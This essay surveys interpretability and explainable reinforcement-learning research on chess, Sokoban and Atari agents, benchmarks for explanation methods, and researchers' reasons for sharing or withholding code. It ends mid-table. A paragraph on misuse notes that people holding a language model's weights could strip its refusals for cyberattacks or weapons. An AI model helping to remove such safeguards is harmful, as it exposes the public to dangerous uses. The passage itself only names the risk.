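AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is an extreme case of how much computation training can take. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run of a million steps, each using 4,096 positions. The run used at most 30 positions per game on average, so it must have needed well over 100 million games, and AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. Studying a finished network takes far less computation. Cruz (2025) ran all the experiments for *Understanding the learned look-ahead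 behavior of chess neural networks* in two days on one gaming graphics card.

### AlphaZero, studied from the inside

DeepMind never published AlphaZero's weights. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* has eight authors. Seven worked at DeepMind or Google Brain, and the eighth was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program that tries out moves. The team studied only the network, which takes a position and returns a probability for every move and a prediction of the result. They wanted to know whether it had learned concepts that people use, such as king safety. For each position they calculated a concept's value c, often with the scoring functions of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. They then recorded the 16,384 activations z in one layer of the network and fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts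 the concept from the activations:

c ≈ w · z + b

If the probe predicts king safety better from a layer's activations than from the raw board, the network has partly computed it by that layer. McGrath and colleagues repeated this test for many concepts, in all 20 layers and at many points in training. At first, piece values best explained the network's evaluation of a position, and king safety and mobility became important much later. The concepts developed in almost the same way in a second training run.

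An outsider could not have traced this history from AlphaZero's final weights alone, because doing so requires copies of the network saved during training. The team also acknowledges that the probes show that information is present in the network but can't show that the network uses it to choose a move.

The team did put some data online, including AlphaZero's opening moves and a simplified version of its activations. Outsiders can look for patterns in these, but they can't give the network a new position or change an activation to see what happens. The next study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also came from people with access, and five of its six authors had worked on the first study. It extracted chess concepts that were rare in human games and used puzzles to teach them to four grandmasters.

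### Leela, studied from the outside

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero, publishes its trained networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used one to study whether a network considers future moves without a search program. Five of the team were at UC Berkeley and one was independent.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. To find positions that require looking ahead, they discarded those that a smaller version of Leela could solve, and then those that the full version got wrong. This left about 22,500. Their main test, activation patching, has three steps:

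1. Change the position slightly, for example by moving one piece, so that the best move is different. The team chose changes that had a large effect on the full network and little effect on the smaller one.
2. Run the network on both positions, and copy the activations for one square in one layer from the changed position into the run on the original.
3. Let the network finish, and measure how much less likely it is to choose the correct move.

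The most interesting square is where the player's second move will land, after the opponent has replied. Patching this square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the square the team had altered, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55. A probe also predicted the second move with 92% accuracy.

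The team then found an attention head that seems to carry information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. A single number in the head controls this link, and setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. None of this would have been possible with recorded games or saved activations, because the network has to continue its calculation after the edit. The method also required the second, smaller version of Leela. All the experiments together took about a day on a fast graphics processor.

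Cruz then reused Jenner and colleagues' puzzles and their modified version of Leela. Leela normally takes earlier positions as input along with the current one, which makes it harder to create altered positions, so they had retrained it to use only the current board. Cruz found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move (counting both players' moves), although the probe's accuracy there was low. Leela also seemed to analyze alternative lines of play.

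The follow-up narrows one of the original claims. In 83% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves share a square. The attention head mattered most when the opponent replied on the same square and the player's next move went elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The head may therefore be part of how Leela handles sacrifices rather than a general mechanism for looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues had raised this possibility and reported weaker results on puzzles without a shared square.

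The earlier analyses left out every puzzle that Leela failed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats them on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network appears to find the right move and then abandon it. The paper concludes that look-ahead works normally in these positions, but learned preferences then override it.

### A Sokoban agent that several teams had to retrain

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a DeepMind agent that solved 99% of unseen levels after a billion steps of training. The agent, known as DRC, has a memory laid out like the game board, which it updates several times before every move. It has no built-in way of simulating future moves, but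 it solved more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move, which suggested that it was using the time to plan.

DeepMind released the levels, some videos and a playable demo. Researchers who wanted to look inside the agent trained their own versions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that replicating the results "proved challenging". They had to extract the original learning curves from the paper's PDF to compare them with their own. Their network's parameter count also differed greatly from the published one. When they asked the original team, the team confirmed that some of the published numbers were typographical errors. An earlier attempt by Chung and colleagues had produced an agent that learned more slowly and reached a lower score.

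Taufeeque and colleagues matched the main agent's learning curve but not the smallest version's. They then released their trained agents, code and analysis data. Meanwhile, Bush, Chung and colleagues had trained another agent with the same basic design for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

| | Agent of Bush and colleagues | Agent that Taufeeque and colleagues released |
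|---|---|---|
| What it sees | A code for the contents of each square | A small colour image |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2.003 billion steps |
| Penalty for each move | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Unseen standard levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The two projects ran at the same time and shared a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so they weren't fully independent. They still produced noticeably different agents.

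### Two agents and two sets of tests

Both teams could read a plan from the agent's memory using linear probes. For each square, one probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box from it, and another predicts how the agent will move there. To test whether the agent uses the plan, the teams edited its memory to represent a different move and watched what it did.

Bush and colleagues tested two kinds of edit to an agent's network, one to change the agent's own route and one to change a box's route. They tested each kind in 200 levels, and made the 400 levels by rotating and reflecting 50 handmade designs. Each level had a short route and a long one, and an edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Edits to the last layer succeeded 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits.

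Taufeeque and colleagues tested on difficult standard levels whether an edit changed the next move as intended. Edits to a box's direction worked in 49.3% of cases, and edits to the agent's direction in 7.1%. Their agent was therefore easier to steer through the boxes, whereas the first team's agent was easier to steer through its own route.

The results may differ because the agents differ or because the tests do. In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the released agent again and noted that the parts of its memory representing its own route affect its moves only when it isn't pushing a box. Their test included moments when it was pushing one. In the handmade levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes before it could push any, so its own route mattered from the start. The tests are therefore probably the cause. Running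 the handmade levels on the released agent would check this directly, because it would change the test but not the agent.

The same paper divides the agent's memory into 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and identifies 59 that represent routes. Preventing these from carrying information between moves lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the agent was the same one as in 2024, the researchers could compare the old and new ways of editing it. Editing the channels that represent the agent's own route worked in 53.2% of cases, versus 20.7% for the old probe on the same measure.

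They also traced how the agent's weights build a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target, a process Bush and colleagues had inferred from pictures of the plans. Multiplying some of these weights by 1.4 allowed the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They repeated parts of the analysis on four other independently trained networks to check that their findings weren't quirks of the first.

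The four people who wrote the 2025 paper had all worked on the 2024 paper, so they would have had the agent even without a public release. The stronger evidence for releasing agents is the retraining that DeepMind could have prevented by publishing its own agent in 2019, which would have given at least three teams an agent to start from. Retraining did show that plans turn up in agents with different inputs and different amounts of training, which studies of a single shared agent could not have established.

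### The Atari Model Zoo

Comparing learning algorithms requires many agents, so retraining takes even more computation. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Such, Madhavan and colleagues released a collection of trained agents covering seven algorithms and 55 Atari games, with at least three training runs for each combination. They trained the agents for five of the algorithms, which required at least 825 runs, and took the others from Dopamine, a Google software package.

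The zoo includes agents saved at several stages of training, such as after one hour, after 400 million frames, or on reaching human-level performance, which allows fairer comparisons between algorithms. Suppose agents from algorithm A look mostly at the enemies in a game, while agents from algorithm B look mostly at the score. If the finished A agents also play much better, the difference might come from skill instead of the algorithm. A researcher can check this by comparing an early A agent with a finished B agent that plays equally well. Only finished agents were available for the two algorithms from Dopamine.

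Such and colleagues used the collection to compare what the algorithms had learned. In Seaquest, three quite different algorithms tended to settle on the same poor strategy, while a fourth, Ape-X, reached different parts of the game. Scores alone would not have shown that the three were playing alike.

The zoo can't supply every agent that XRL researchers need. Its agents see the last four frames and have no memory beyond them, so Koul and colleagues could not have used them to study what agents remember. Atrey and colleagues trained new agents in 2019, after the zoo appeared, because their experiments used the rewritten games in ToyBox. Old agents can also become hard to load as software changes. The zoo partly avoids this by including recordings of each agent's play and internal activity, which researchers can analyse without running the agent.

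### Language models trained with RL

Some recent language models also learn through RL, which rewards them for answers that are correct or that people prefer. Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises its plans with how DeepSeek-R1, a language model, sometimes corrects itself partway through its written reasoning.

The written correction might reflect a change in the model's internal plan, or the model might have already settled on its answer and written the correction because RL had rewarded that style. Testing this the way researchers tested the Sokoban agent requires reading the model's activations, changing them and checking whether the answer changes. Outsiders usually can't do this when a company offers a model only through a website or a paid interface, because these usually return only text. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so outsiders with the hardware can run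 these tests on it. To isolate what RL changed, they would also need the model as it was before RL, just as studying how AlphaZero learned chess concepts required copies from earlier in training.

### Why comparing these histories isn't enough

Openness may not be the only reason that research on AlphaZero and Leela differed. Leela's open network attracted outside researchers, who tested cause and effect, while a small group with access studied AlphaZero's closed network. But McGrath and colleagues could have edited AlphaZero's activations too, and chose different questions. The Leela studies also came later, when researchers had more experience with activation patching, and used a type of network that made it easy to track each square.

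AlphaZero is closed, so outsiders study strong chess networks using Leela Chess Zero, an open alternative built by volunteers. They still can't check the published claims about AlphaZero itself. Building Leela also took a large shared effort, and a less popular game might not have attracted enough volunteers.

These cases, like the later tests of public methods, are well known because someone did the research, so they leave out released agents that nobody downloaded. Developers may also be more likely to release agents they expect others to find interesting.

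### Reasons to keep a trained agent private

Misuse is the most serious reason to keep an agent's weights private, because people with access to them can change the agent as well as explain it. Jenner and colleagues retrained Leela to ignore earlier positions, and Taufeeque and colleagues altered the Sokoban agent to solve larger puzzles. Someone with a language model's weights could use similar techniques to remove its refusals to help with cyberattacks or weapons. The developer can't withdraw the weights once other people have copies. Keeping them private doesn't prevent all misuse, but it lets the developer monitor requests and cut off users.

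The obvious misuse of a chess network is cheating in online games. Strong chess programs are already free, so releasing one more would make little difference. It is hard to think of any harmful use for a Sokoban agent.

The commercial reasons for withholding a trained agent also depend on the kind of agent. If a company that sells access to a language model released the model, competitors could offer the same service without paying for the training. Releasing a trading or advertising agent could reveal a strategy that works only while it is secret. A research agent for an Atari game has no customers, but its developer may want to publish more papers about it before others do.

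Even harmless agents take work to support. Such and colleagues found it difficult to extract agents from the software used to train them, and small differences in how programs prepare game images can make comparisons unreliable. Someone has to save the right version of the environment, write instructions and perhaps answer questions for years. But developers can release an agent without promising support, and even a poorly documented agent may save others from retraining it.

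Developers who can't publish an agent could let outsiders submit experiments to run on it. Outsiders studying planning would need to be able to change the agent's activations, since recordings alone can't show what the agent would do after an edit. Small game agents rarely need this arrangement. The main Sokoban agent, for example, has 1.29 million parameters, which fit in a file of about 5 megabytes.

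## Shared benchmarks and software libraries

To compare two explanation methods from separate repositories, a researcher has to get both running on the same agent and then decide how to score the results. A benchmark puts agents, environments, explanation methods and scoring programs in one codebase, so each researcher doesn't have to repeat this work. For example, connecting seven methods separately to agents from four environments takes 28 pieces of code. If all the methods and agents follow one format, 11 are enough, and an eighth method needs only one more.

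By Saulières's count, only 55 of 238 papers compare their explanations with those of another XRL method, so the field could benefit from a shared system for making these comparisons.

### XRL-Bench

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a public benchmark for methods that score how much each state feature matters to the agent's decision. They work at NetEase, a Chinese games company, and one of the benchmark's six environments is a NetEase basketball game.

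| Environment | What the agent observes | Possible actions | Recorded state-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty (basketball) | 520 numbers | 52 | 18,889 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 numbers | 4 | 219,392 |
| Cart Pole | 4 numbers | 2 | 125,228 |
| Flappy Bird | 12 numbers | 2 | 129,248 |
| Breakout | Screen images | 4 | 3,776 |
| Pong | Screen images | 6 | 4,000 |

Each environment comes with a trained agent and recordings of its play, so every explainer is tested on the same agent. But because each environment has only one agent, a ranking of explainers may partly reflect that agent's particular behavior.

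The benchmark includes seven explainers for environments with numerical inputs, five of which also work on images. Two are saliency methods designed for RL: the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, and SARFA, which focuses on the action the agent chose. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the agent's behaviour around one state. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients all use the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to each input.

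The seventh, TabularSHAP, is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It trains a large set of decision trees to predict the agent's action from the recorded states, then calculates Shapley values for the trees. It therefore needs only the recordings, not the agent. As with VIPER's trees, the explanations are only as reliable as the trees' imitation of the agent.

### How the benchmark scores an explanation

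Two of the fidelity metrics, AIM and AUM, replace features with a reference value such as zero and measure how often the model still chooses the same action. AIM replaces the k features that the explainer ranked as most important, so a low score is good. AUM replaces the k least important, so a high score is good. (The text describes AUM as a measure of disparity, which would make a low score good, but the results table treats high scores as better. The scoring code is public, so a reader can check.)

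The other two, PGI and PGU, add a little random noise instead of replacing the features. PGI adds it to the k most important features and measures the average change in the model's output f:

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where x is the original state and x′ is the noisy one. PGU does the same for the k least important features. A good explainer should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Xiong and colleagues calculate all four metrics for every value of k and report the area under the resulting curve.

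These two pairs of metrics can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose an agent goes right whenever 3a + b is above 1, and that in the current state a is 0 and b is 2. One explainer ranks a as more important and another ranks b as more important. Replacing a with zero changes nothing, because a is already zero, while replacing b with zero changes the agent's action. AIM therefore gives a better score to the explainer that ranked b higher. But changing a by 0.1 moves the sum by 0.3, while changing b by 0.1 moves it by only 0.1, so PGI gives a better score to the explainer that ranked a higher. Both results are reasonable, because the output is most sensitive to a, but b is the reason the agent is going right.

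The fifth metric, relative input stability (RIS), measures how much an explanation changes when the state changes slightly:

RIS = largest value of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ ÷ ‖(x − x′)/x‖

Here e and e′ are the explanations for x and a nearby state x′, and the formula sets a minimum for the divisor so that it can't be zero. If a 1% change in a feature changes its importance from 0.50 to 0.52, which is 4%, the ratio is 4. Lower scores are better. An explainer that gave the same importances for every state would get a perfect score of 0, so stability is useful only alongside a measure of fidelity.

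### A winner on one pair of metrics

TabularSHAP has the best AIM or AUM score in seven out of eight cases across the four environments that use numbers. On PGI and PGU it comes first in only one out of eight, while TabularLIME comes first in four. The Cart Pole results, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, show how strongly the metrics can conflict:

| Explainer | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
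|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| Blur method | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |

Adding noise to the features that TabularSHAP ranked as important changed the output less than adding noise to the ones it ranked as unimportant, so its ranking is backwards by that test. TabularLIME's ranking is backwards by the test that removes features, because the model kept its action more often when the supposedly important features were missing. The three gradient methods did reasonably well on both tests.

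The invented example may be part of the reason. The four numbers the agent observes stay close to zero while the pole is balanced, so replacing one with zero often changes little.

Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results on PGI and PGU to uncertainty introduced by noise, and argue that perturbation lacks a solid theory. They may be right, but they devised AIM and AUM themselves by adapting an existing accuracy measure, and these metrics also perturb features, by replacing them with zero. A reader who prefers PGI and PGU can reach a different conclusion from the same table.

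Two details of the set-up may also have affected how the explainers ranked. Some explainers give features negative importance, so Xiong and colleagues ranked features by both signed and absolute importance and kept the better score. SARFA and the blur method produce only positive values, so their two rankings were identical and they could not benefit from this choice. All the explainers ran with the default settings of their original implementations, even though the blur method was designed for images, not lists of numbers.

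The most persuasive evidence for TabularSHAP comes from outside the benchmark. In the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint, NetEase's bots attacked twice before using a special skill, where an expert player would attack only once. TabularSHAP attributed this mainly to a feature marking the skill as unavailable. The engineers then found a bug in the game's interface, which didn't register that the bot was still on the ground after an attack. Once they fixed it, the bots learned the expert move. One success doesn't show that TabularSHAP would be better for debugging than the other six explainers, but none of the five metrics measures usefulness for debugging.

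### Saliency methods on four Atari games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five saliency methods on agents for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. All the agents were deep Q-networks from OpenAI's Baselines library. The benchmark code is public.

They first ran a sanity check, in which they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. A map that describes what the agent has learned should change a great deal. Most methods passed, but maps from the blur method hardly changed when the output layer became random.

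The cause was the saliency formula, which sums the changes in every action's score. When Huber and colleagues replaced it with one that uses only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. A reader could criticise the formula from the original paper alone, as the SARFA paper had already done, but the experiment measured how much the formula mattered.

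The second test starts with an entirely black or random noise screen. It then uncovers the real pixels, 84 at a time, beginning with those the map marks as most relevant. If the map is right, the network's output for the chosen action should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

Huber and colleagues measured two outputs. The Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is, while the advantage reflects only how much better the action is than the situation's overall value. The score display in Pac-Man illustrates the difference because it shows how well the game is going but not which way to turn. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the display, while the other methods' maps regularly did.

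Combining two outputs with two kinds of hidden screen gives four versions of the test. In Frostbite, each version has a different winner:

| Saliency map | Q-value, black screen | Advantage, black screen | Q-value, random screen | Advantage, random screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **5.65** | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Blur method | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| SARFA | 1.53 | **1.22** | 0.73 | 0.20 |
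| RISE | 2.40 | 0.25 | **0.92** | 0.35 |
| Random map | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.88 | **0.40** |

Occlusion covers one patch of the screen at a time, and RISE covers many random areas at once. The fifth method, LIME, had three versions, none of which performed best in Frostbite. On the random screen, even the best methods were barely distinguishable from a map of random numbers.

The result also depended on a single setting. In the table, the occlusion method used black patches. When Huber and colleagues changed them to grey, its Q-value score on the random screen rose from 0.56 to 3.54, higher than any method in the table, but its results on the black screen fell to about the level of a random map. They had already tested 4,918 combinations of settings to give the methods a fair chance, and found none that did well on every version. XRL-Bench used default settings, so its poor results for SARFA and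 the blur method may be due as much to the defaults as to the methods.

Researchers who want to add SARFA to a benchmark of their own also have to get its formula right. SARFA combines Δp, the fall in the probability of the chosen action, with a number K:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The 2021 preprint of *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* defines the term K in SARFA's saliency formula as D, a measure of how much the relative probabilities of the other actions change. The 2022 journal version defines K as 1/(1 + D). Suppose covering part of the screen lowers the probability of the chosen action by 0.4 and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so that D is 0. SARFA should highlight this area. The journal formula gives it a saliency of 0.57, but the preprint's formula gives it 0. Readers can check the public code to see which formula produced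 the published scores.

### How often metrics disagree

Outside RL, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested the metrics on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explanation methods to networks that classify images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe an object's shape), with three datasets and three network designs for each kind of input. Not every method works on every network, which leaves 378 combinations of method, network and dataset. LATEC scores each one with 20 metrics, giving 7,560 results.

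Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, which XRL researchers usually call fidelity. For images, LRP Attention ranks first out of 17 methods on three of these metrics, including pixel flipping, which measures how the output changes as pixels are altered in order of importance. It ranks last on another of the eleven, sufficiency. The related method LRP ranks first on sufficiency but no higher than eleventh on any of the other ten. Someone introducing either method could therefore choose a recognised metric on which it ranks first.

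Klein and colleagues also tested whether metrics for the same criterion agreed on a method's rank significantly more than random rankings would. On images, the metrics did so in a large majority of cases for three of the methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including occlusion.

Agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee that they are right. The three complexity metrics, which measure how simple an explanation is to understand, agreed almost perfectly. But they treat each pixel separately, so they give better scores to a few scattered pixels than to one clear region. Klein and colleagues thought the maps with clear regions looked simpler, although the metrics ranked them as more complex.

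The LATEC paper recommends using many metrics, ranking the methods on each, and reporting both the average and the spread of the ranks. By this standard, expected gradients, also known as GradientSHAP, was among the most faithful and robust methods. In XRL-Bench, it came first on only one of the 16 fidelity scores for numerical environments. The two results are compatible, since LATEC's rankings were fairly consistent across datasets and networks but changed substantially with the kind of input. They suggest that XRL researchers can't assume the best method for image classification will also be the best for XRL.

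LATEC released all 326,790 saliency maps and 378,000 scores. Anyone who distrusts one metric can remove it and recalculate the ranking without running any networks. For a benchmark, these intermediate results may be as valuable as the code.

### Shared environments and toolkits

Some shared resources provide common inputs or test environments rather than ranking methods. OCAtari, for instance, supplies the objects on an Atari screen and their positions as well as the raw pixels. A decision tree can then use tests that a person can follow, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, rather than whether pixel 3,912 is bright. Teams that use the same object list can compare readable policies without each writing their own program to detect objects. HackAtari builds on OCAtari by adding modified versions of the games, so researchers can test whether an agent copes with a change.

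The object list also affects the result. If the list leaves out the score display, a policy that uses the list cannot depend on the display, even though agents that play from pixels sometimes do.

XAITK, the toolkit from DARPA's explainable AI programme, collects explanation software for reuse. The tutorial for its saliency library runs Greydanus's Breakout agent. Such a toolkit makes a method easier to run but doesn't show which conclusions the output supports, and Atrey and colleagues found that explanations based on saliency maps are often unfalsifiable.

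Shared code spreads mistakes. If several teams import the same faulty library, they will get the same wrong answer and appear to confirm each other. Checking a library against at least one independent implementation would reduce this risk.

XRL-Bench also needs maintenance, because its saved agents and recordings come from particular versions of its games, such as LunarLander-v2. The Atlantis scores changed with a default limit on episode length, and an update to the underlying package can cause similar changes. If the saved agents stop loading, the recordings will still be enough for TabularSHAP.

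### Explanations that the metrics can't score

The main criticism of these benchmarks is that they cover only what is easy to score. XRL-Bench accepts only methods that assign importance to features. It cannot score HIGHLIGHTS, which produces a video summary and so has no ranked features to replace with zero. Researchers who relied on such benchmarks might neglect policy summaries because the benchmarks cannot score them.

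User studies can compare very different kinds of explanation, because every participant answers the same questions whichever explanation they see. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used 124 non-experts to test saliency maps and bars showing the rewards that an agent expects. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* compares decision trees, programs and two kinds of text. Pierson and colleagues (2024), whose user study Saulières describes, compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps, graphs of the agent's behaviour, and these graphs with saliency maps.

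*The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, a thesis by Pierson, appears to cover the same study. Pierson reports that the new explanations led to more correct answers about the agents and their strategies, though which explanation helped most depended on the context. People's trust in their assessments did not directly correlate with how well they did, so researchers who measured only trust could have recommended the wrong explanation.

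Among benchmark developers, Xiong and colleagues reply that human studies are expensive, that their results vary with participants' skill, and that people tend to prefer simple explanations whether or not they are accurate. Huber and colleagues similarly argue that a user study may measure only how convincing a saliency map looks. Fidelity metrics are meant to detect explanations that are clear and popular but wrong about the agent.

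A more modest reply is that automatic tests should come first and human studies later. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) accept that evaluating explanations ideally requires people, but want researchers to be able to develop methods before then. Their benchmark uses artificial data whose probabilities are known exactly, so researchers can calculate the true Shapley values and measure how close each explainer comes, instead of relying on an indirect test such as replacing features with zero. Users still have to choose between two definitions of a missing feature, one suited to explaining the model and the other to explaining the data.

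Doing the same for agents is harder. Huber and colleagues point out that RL has no ready-made dataset to modify, and that it isn't clear how an artificial feature should affect an agent's long-term decisions. But there are partial solutions. The six-square grid world is small enough to compute exact Shapley values. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the screen and trained agents to copy moves from them, so the researchers knew what a good saliency map should highlight.

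Running automated tests on explainers before user studies makes sense only if the methods that pass help people more often than those that fail. Researchers could check this by taking explainers from the top, middle and bottom of a benchmark and giving them to participants with the same agent and task. If the benchmark ranking were unrelated to how much the explainers helped participants, there would be no good reason to use it to filter out methods.

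Tests with people can also become more objective and easier to share. *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable Reinforcement Learning* proposes measuring how well explanations help people debug an agent or work with one, and demonstrates this in a grid-based environment. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha note that earlier work on people collaborating with agents relied on hand-written policies in custom environments. They instead use a learned policy in an established benchmark environment to compare written and spoken explanations, so another team could test a different explanation on the same task.

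Policy summaries may also be possible to score automatically. When Huber and colleagues were tuning their saliency methods, they needed ten game states to represent a full set of 1,000. They tried ten random selections and 12 made by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, and checked which ones produced nearly the same ranking of 28 groups of settings as the full set. HIGHLIGHTS gave the best results when it avoided choosing similar states, but did worse than random selection when it didn't. The test measures only whether a summary is representative for one technical purpose, but it gives a numerical score to a kind of explanation that XRL-Bench leaves out.

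## Surveys of researchers and studies of citations

A benchmark can include an explanation method only if someone supplies a working version of it, and two-thirds of the XRL studies in Bekkemoen's tables had no public code. To find out why, some researchers asked colleagues why they withhold code, and others checked whether papers with code are cited more often.

### What researchers dislike about sharing

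Stodden (2010), in *The Scientific Method in Practice*, surveyed people who had registered for the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Stodden wrote only to American university addresses, so that everyone worked under the same intellectual-property law, and received 134 replies from 593 people (23%). PhD students made up 42% of them. Respondents rated about 30 factors by how strongly each pushed them towards or away from sharing. These were the main reasons against:

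| Reason not to share | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clean up and document | 78% | 56% |
| Answering users' questions | 52% | 34% |
| Others may use it without citation | 45% | 44% |
| Patents and other intellectual-property limits | 40% | not asked |
| Legal barriers such as copyright | 34% | 41% |
| Competitors may get an advantage | 32% | 34% |
| Possible loss of future publications | 31% | 36% |
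| Time to check privacy and other administrative concerns | not asked | 39% |

In Stodden's survey, about half of those who answered a question on being scooped believed that someone had beaten them to at least one publication, but fewer than a third counted the loss of future papers as a reason to keep code private. The work of cleaning up and supporting code bothered them much more. One respondent wrote that this work outweighed the other pros and cons so heavily that Stodden should treat the answer as being on a log scale.

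Stodden also checked the respondents' own websites and found that only 30% had posted code there, although 74% had said they were comfortable posting it after publication. Some had probably used a lab page or a public repository instead, since 81% said they had shared at least some code. People who had posted code or data cited clean-up time as a reason for withholding code nearly as often as people who hadn't (71% against 82%), and none of the other reasons differed significantly between the two groups either. Only 44 people had posted code or data, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the ranking of reasons may reflect what researchers dislike about sharing rather than what decides whether they share.

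*Survey about Barriers and Solutions for Enhancing Computational Reproducibility in Scientific Research* (2025), a more recent survey of computational researchers in many fields, found a similar order of barriers. A European project posted the survey as an open link in 2024, so it has no response rate. Of the 133 people who completed it, 82% were in Europe. Among the 113 who answered the question about code, 65% agreed that lack of time for documentation was a barrier, 51% said the same of pressure to publish and 42% of lack of funding. 54% disagreed that they might lose publications by sharing code.

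Neither survey used a random sample, and people who care about openness were probably more likely to reply. Stodden's survey also excluded company researchers, so it may understate restrictions by employers.

### What they say when someone asks for the code

For *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, a team looked for the code behind 601 papers, mostly from 2012, and emailed the papers' authors when a search turned up nothing. The refusals give reasons in real cases:

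- Only one student knew how to run the prototype, and the student had left.
- Three disks had crashed at once and taken the whole implementation with them.
- A company owned the code. In another case, three universities owned part of it.
- One group had stopped sharing its system because helping outsiders took more time than its own research.
- After a bad experience, one team wanted to know in advance if anyone planned to use its code in a published comparison.

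In the first two cases, there was no usable program to send by the time the request arrived. Nobody had weighed the benefits of openness against its drawbacks, so these were not really decisions to withhold code. Uploading the code when the paper came out would have saved the second program and possibly made the first one usable.

The last reason matters for XRL because XRL-Bench has already tested the blur method on inputs it wasn't designed for. An author who expects such a test has a reason to keep the code private, or at least to state clearly what the code is for.

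### Do papers with code get more citations?

Papers released with code are usually cited more often. *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) covers 374 papers, including 127 from 2014. The 37 papers from that year whose authors had released code or a compiled program had a median of 67 citations, 56% more than the median of 43 for the rest. In image processing, Vandewalle found that papers with code had about twice the citation rate of those without.

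Zhou and colleagues found that the most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers consistently came with open code. This is less informative than it sounds, because many rarely cited papers may have open code too.

*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) examined both code release and whether others can reproduce the work, which are separate questions. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had concluded in 2021 that findings that fail to replicate attract more citations. Their statistical model assumed that the variance of the citation counts equals the mean, but in their data the mean was 438 and the variance was 504,639.

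Raff repeated the simple analysis in six ways, changing the model, the source of the citation counts and whether medical papers were included. Papers that failed to replicate did not have more citations than replicated papers in any of the six, but the estimates varied widely. On the log scale that such models normally use, most of the coefficients mean that replicated papers had between 2% and 78% more citations. One coefficient (4.459) would mean 86 times as many, which is almost certainly a misprint or a failed fit.

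The instability arose because the data mixed fields with different citation habits and replication rates. Raff therefore modeled citations year by year and estimated a separate effect for each field. Papers that replicated successfully were cited more in medicine, but there was no clear difference in psychology, economics or social science.

Raff then applied a similar model to the machine-learning papers from the 2019 study of reimplementation. Papers that Raff had reproduced had higher citation rates, and so did papers with public code. Raff plots these effects without giving percentages. The model accounts for features such as a paper's references, tables and venue. Many of the papers interested Raff personally, and Raff's own attempts alone determined which papers counted as reproducible.

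### Why the gap may not come from the code

Well-resourced groups may both share more code and attract more citations. The following numbers are invented:

| Type of group | Papers | Papers with code | Average citations, with or without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Small | 100 | 20 | 20 |

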